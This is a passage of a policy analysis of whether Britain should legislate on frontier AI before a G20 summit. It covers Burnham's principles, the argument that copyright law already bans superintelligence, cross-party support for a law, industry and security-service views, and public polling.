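4. Countries should direct the technology towards good uses and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

He presented these to the senior MPs the day after receiving a letter from AISI. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also revealed that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He has set up and chairs a Cabinet committee on AI.

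There are good reasons to seek agreement first. If 20 countries write 20 different laws, developers will spend a lot on paperwork and may skip the smaller markets. A common standard would remove most of the risk that a British law drives companies away, because they would face the same duties elsewhere. Burnham may also find it easier to win over the United States, which in September asked companies to withhold models from AISI, if he has not just imposed a law on American companies.

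But Britain would still need its own law even after a successful summit. G20 declarations are political promises. In 2019 the group's members endorsed principles for trustworthy AI, drawn from the OECD's, but companies could ignore them without breaking the law. A treaty would bind the governments that joined it, but British courts could not enforce it against a company until Parliament had passed an Act. Ministers can therefore legislate now, legislate later, or rely on voluntary promises again, as they did after Bletchley and Seoul.

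Waiting also leaves less time to act. If the trend that AISI measured continues, models at the time of the summit will manage cyber tasks roughly five times as long as those they can manage today. If ministers began drafting a bill after November 2027, it would have little more than a year and a half to become law and take effect before the next general election, which must be held by August 2029. The Online Safety Act took much longer. Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit. He mentioned the cyber bill as one way to add requirements, but acknowledged that it does not fully address the wider problem.

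Britain has legislated ahead of other countries before. The Climate Change Act 2008 set a legal target for cutting emissions seven years before the Paris Agreement, and other countries later copied parts of it. The comparison slightly overstates the case for an early AI law, because a developer could respond by withholding a model from Britain, while an oil company could not have responded to the Act by refusing to sell petrol there. Still, a minister who asks other governments to require incident reports will be more convincing if Britain already requires them.

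Ministers could also legislate and negotiate at the same time. Burnham's second and third principles closely match the gaps the committee identified in incident reporting and independent verification. The government could publish a draft bill on those two subjects in early 2027, negotiate while Parliament examined it, and change the details to match whatever the G20 agreed. Whether verification would be compulsory is a harder question. Burnham called for independent experts to check developers, but six days later Reynolds ruled out a legal duty to test models before release. Both positions can be government policy only if developers agree to the checks.

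### Whether copyright law already bans superintelligence

At the Labour conference, Narayan gave a different reason for doing nothing. According to Breese, he said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. The country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and he said copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model based on the transformer, the design behind today's leading models.

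Training these models involves copying huge collections of text and images, much of it in copyright. In Britain a commercial developer generally needs permission to copy copyrighted work. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". He took the minister to mean that obtaining rights over so much material is difficult and expensive. A developer can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue for compensation, but prosecutors are unlikely to have a criminal case.

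Breese also quotes Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing on the nearest thing to a test case. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI for copying its pictures to train an image generator. By the time of the trial, Getty had accepted that it had no evidence the training took place in Britain and dropped that part of the claim. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures.

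The case shows why copyright law is a poor substitute for a safety law. It encourages developers to train their models abroad but does little to keep those models out of Britain. It lets a company that can pay for licences build a system of any capability, yet prohibits training a harmless model on pirated novels. Ministers have also considered giving up this supposed protection against superintelligence for the sake of investment. In December 2024 they proposed an exception that would have let developers train on copyrighted work unless its owners objected.

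Narayan's point about data centres is better. Britain hosts only a small share of the world's computing power for AI, so nobody is likely to train the first superintelligent system here soon. But he was answering a call to ban superintelligence, while the committee is mostly concerned with models that already exist.

### Who supports a law

The disagreement does not follow party lines. The Conservative peer Lord Harper told the Lords in June that he did not want a single AI regulator, and that existing regulators should apply principles and balance them against their duties on growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He acknowledged that his view was no surprise, because he had belonged to the government that designed the system. Holmes, also a Conservative, has argued for an AI Authority for three years. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones wanted emergency powers in the cyber bill. Labour's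 Byrne and Sobel are pressing their own ministers.

In September more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Burnham to support Sobel's ban on superintelligence and seek an international agreement through the G20. Stan reports that the signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, 15 former ministers, and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The campaign group ControlAI published the letter. Another campaign group, PauseAI UK (2026), said in written evidence in January 2026 that it had coordinated the earlier letter about the Seoul commitments, which over 60 politicians signed.

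These letters show that support is broad, but not how strong it is. An MP risks very little by signing a letter, and the 70 signatories are a small fraction of the more than 1,400 members of the two Houses. Some of the pressure also comes from the same few people. Sobel, for example, sponsored the ban, proposed the shutdown power in the cyber bill and chairs the committee that asked for a single regulator.

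The heads of the security services have given the campaign unexpected help. Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called in early December for testing before release to become the norm. Her speech does not contradict Reynolds outright, because a norm need not be a law. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, had warned in October about rogue actors' interest in using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither agency gains much from frightening the public about American software, so their warnings are more credible than a campaign group's. However, neither is an expert on how regulation would affect the industry.

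Views within the industry differ. Burnham said that people at the leading developers, including Anthropic, had told him that "intervention is needed" because even they were worried about the pace. Anthropic had already asked for a statutory power to block unsafe releases in the United States. Jaan Tallinn, who has invested in the company, appeared on the same BBC programme as Reynolds and called for a pause in training. But a company or investor can want intervention in general and still oppose a particular bill.

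Developers can also pay people to make their case privately, and even those that want a law may want to influence its contents. Onwurah complained in her letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spends public money on research, much of it related to AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest.

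The trade association techUK, which represents a much wider range of companies, has promoted the Growth Lab as a way to speed up the use of AI. Most technology businesses use or adapt other people's models, so a law limited to frontier developers would hardly affect them as long as they could still buy the models. A single AI regulator would affect many of them directly. Free-market think tanks have made their strongest objections in the United States, where the James Madison Institute opposed government review of models before release, arguing that it amounted to requiring approval. The same objection applies to the committee's power to halt a model, but it has little force against a duty to report that an agent has broken into somebody's computers.

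### What the polls show

Most people in Britain tell pollsters they want AI regulated. Holmes cites 2025 research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. In the institute's survey with the Alan Turing Institute, almost as many wanted officials to be able to stop the use of dangerous AI products.

Those results concern AI in general, including the software that banks and employers use. YouGov asked more directly about frontier AI in January 2025, in a poll of 2,344 adults for ControlAI. Time magazine reported that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Only 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

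A campaign group paid for that poll, and it is hard to say no to a question about proving that something is safe. Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, so a law requiring such proof would amount to a ban. Support for even a limited ban was 27 percentage points lower. The poll is also nearly two years old. Ministers would learn more by asking people whether they would wait a few weeks longer for new models in exchange for independent testing, because Reynolds says Britain would face that choice.
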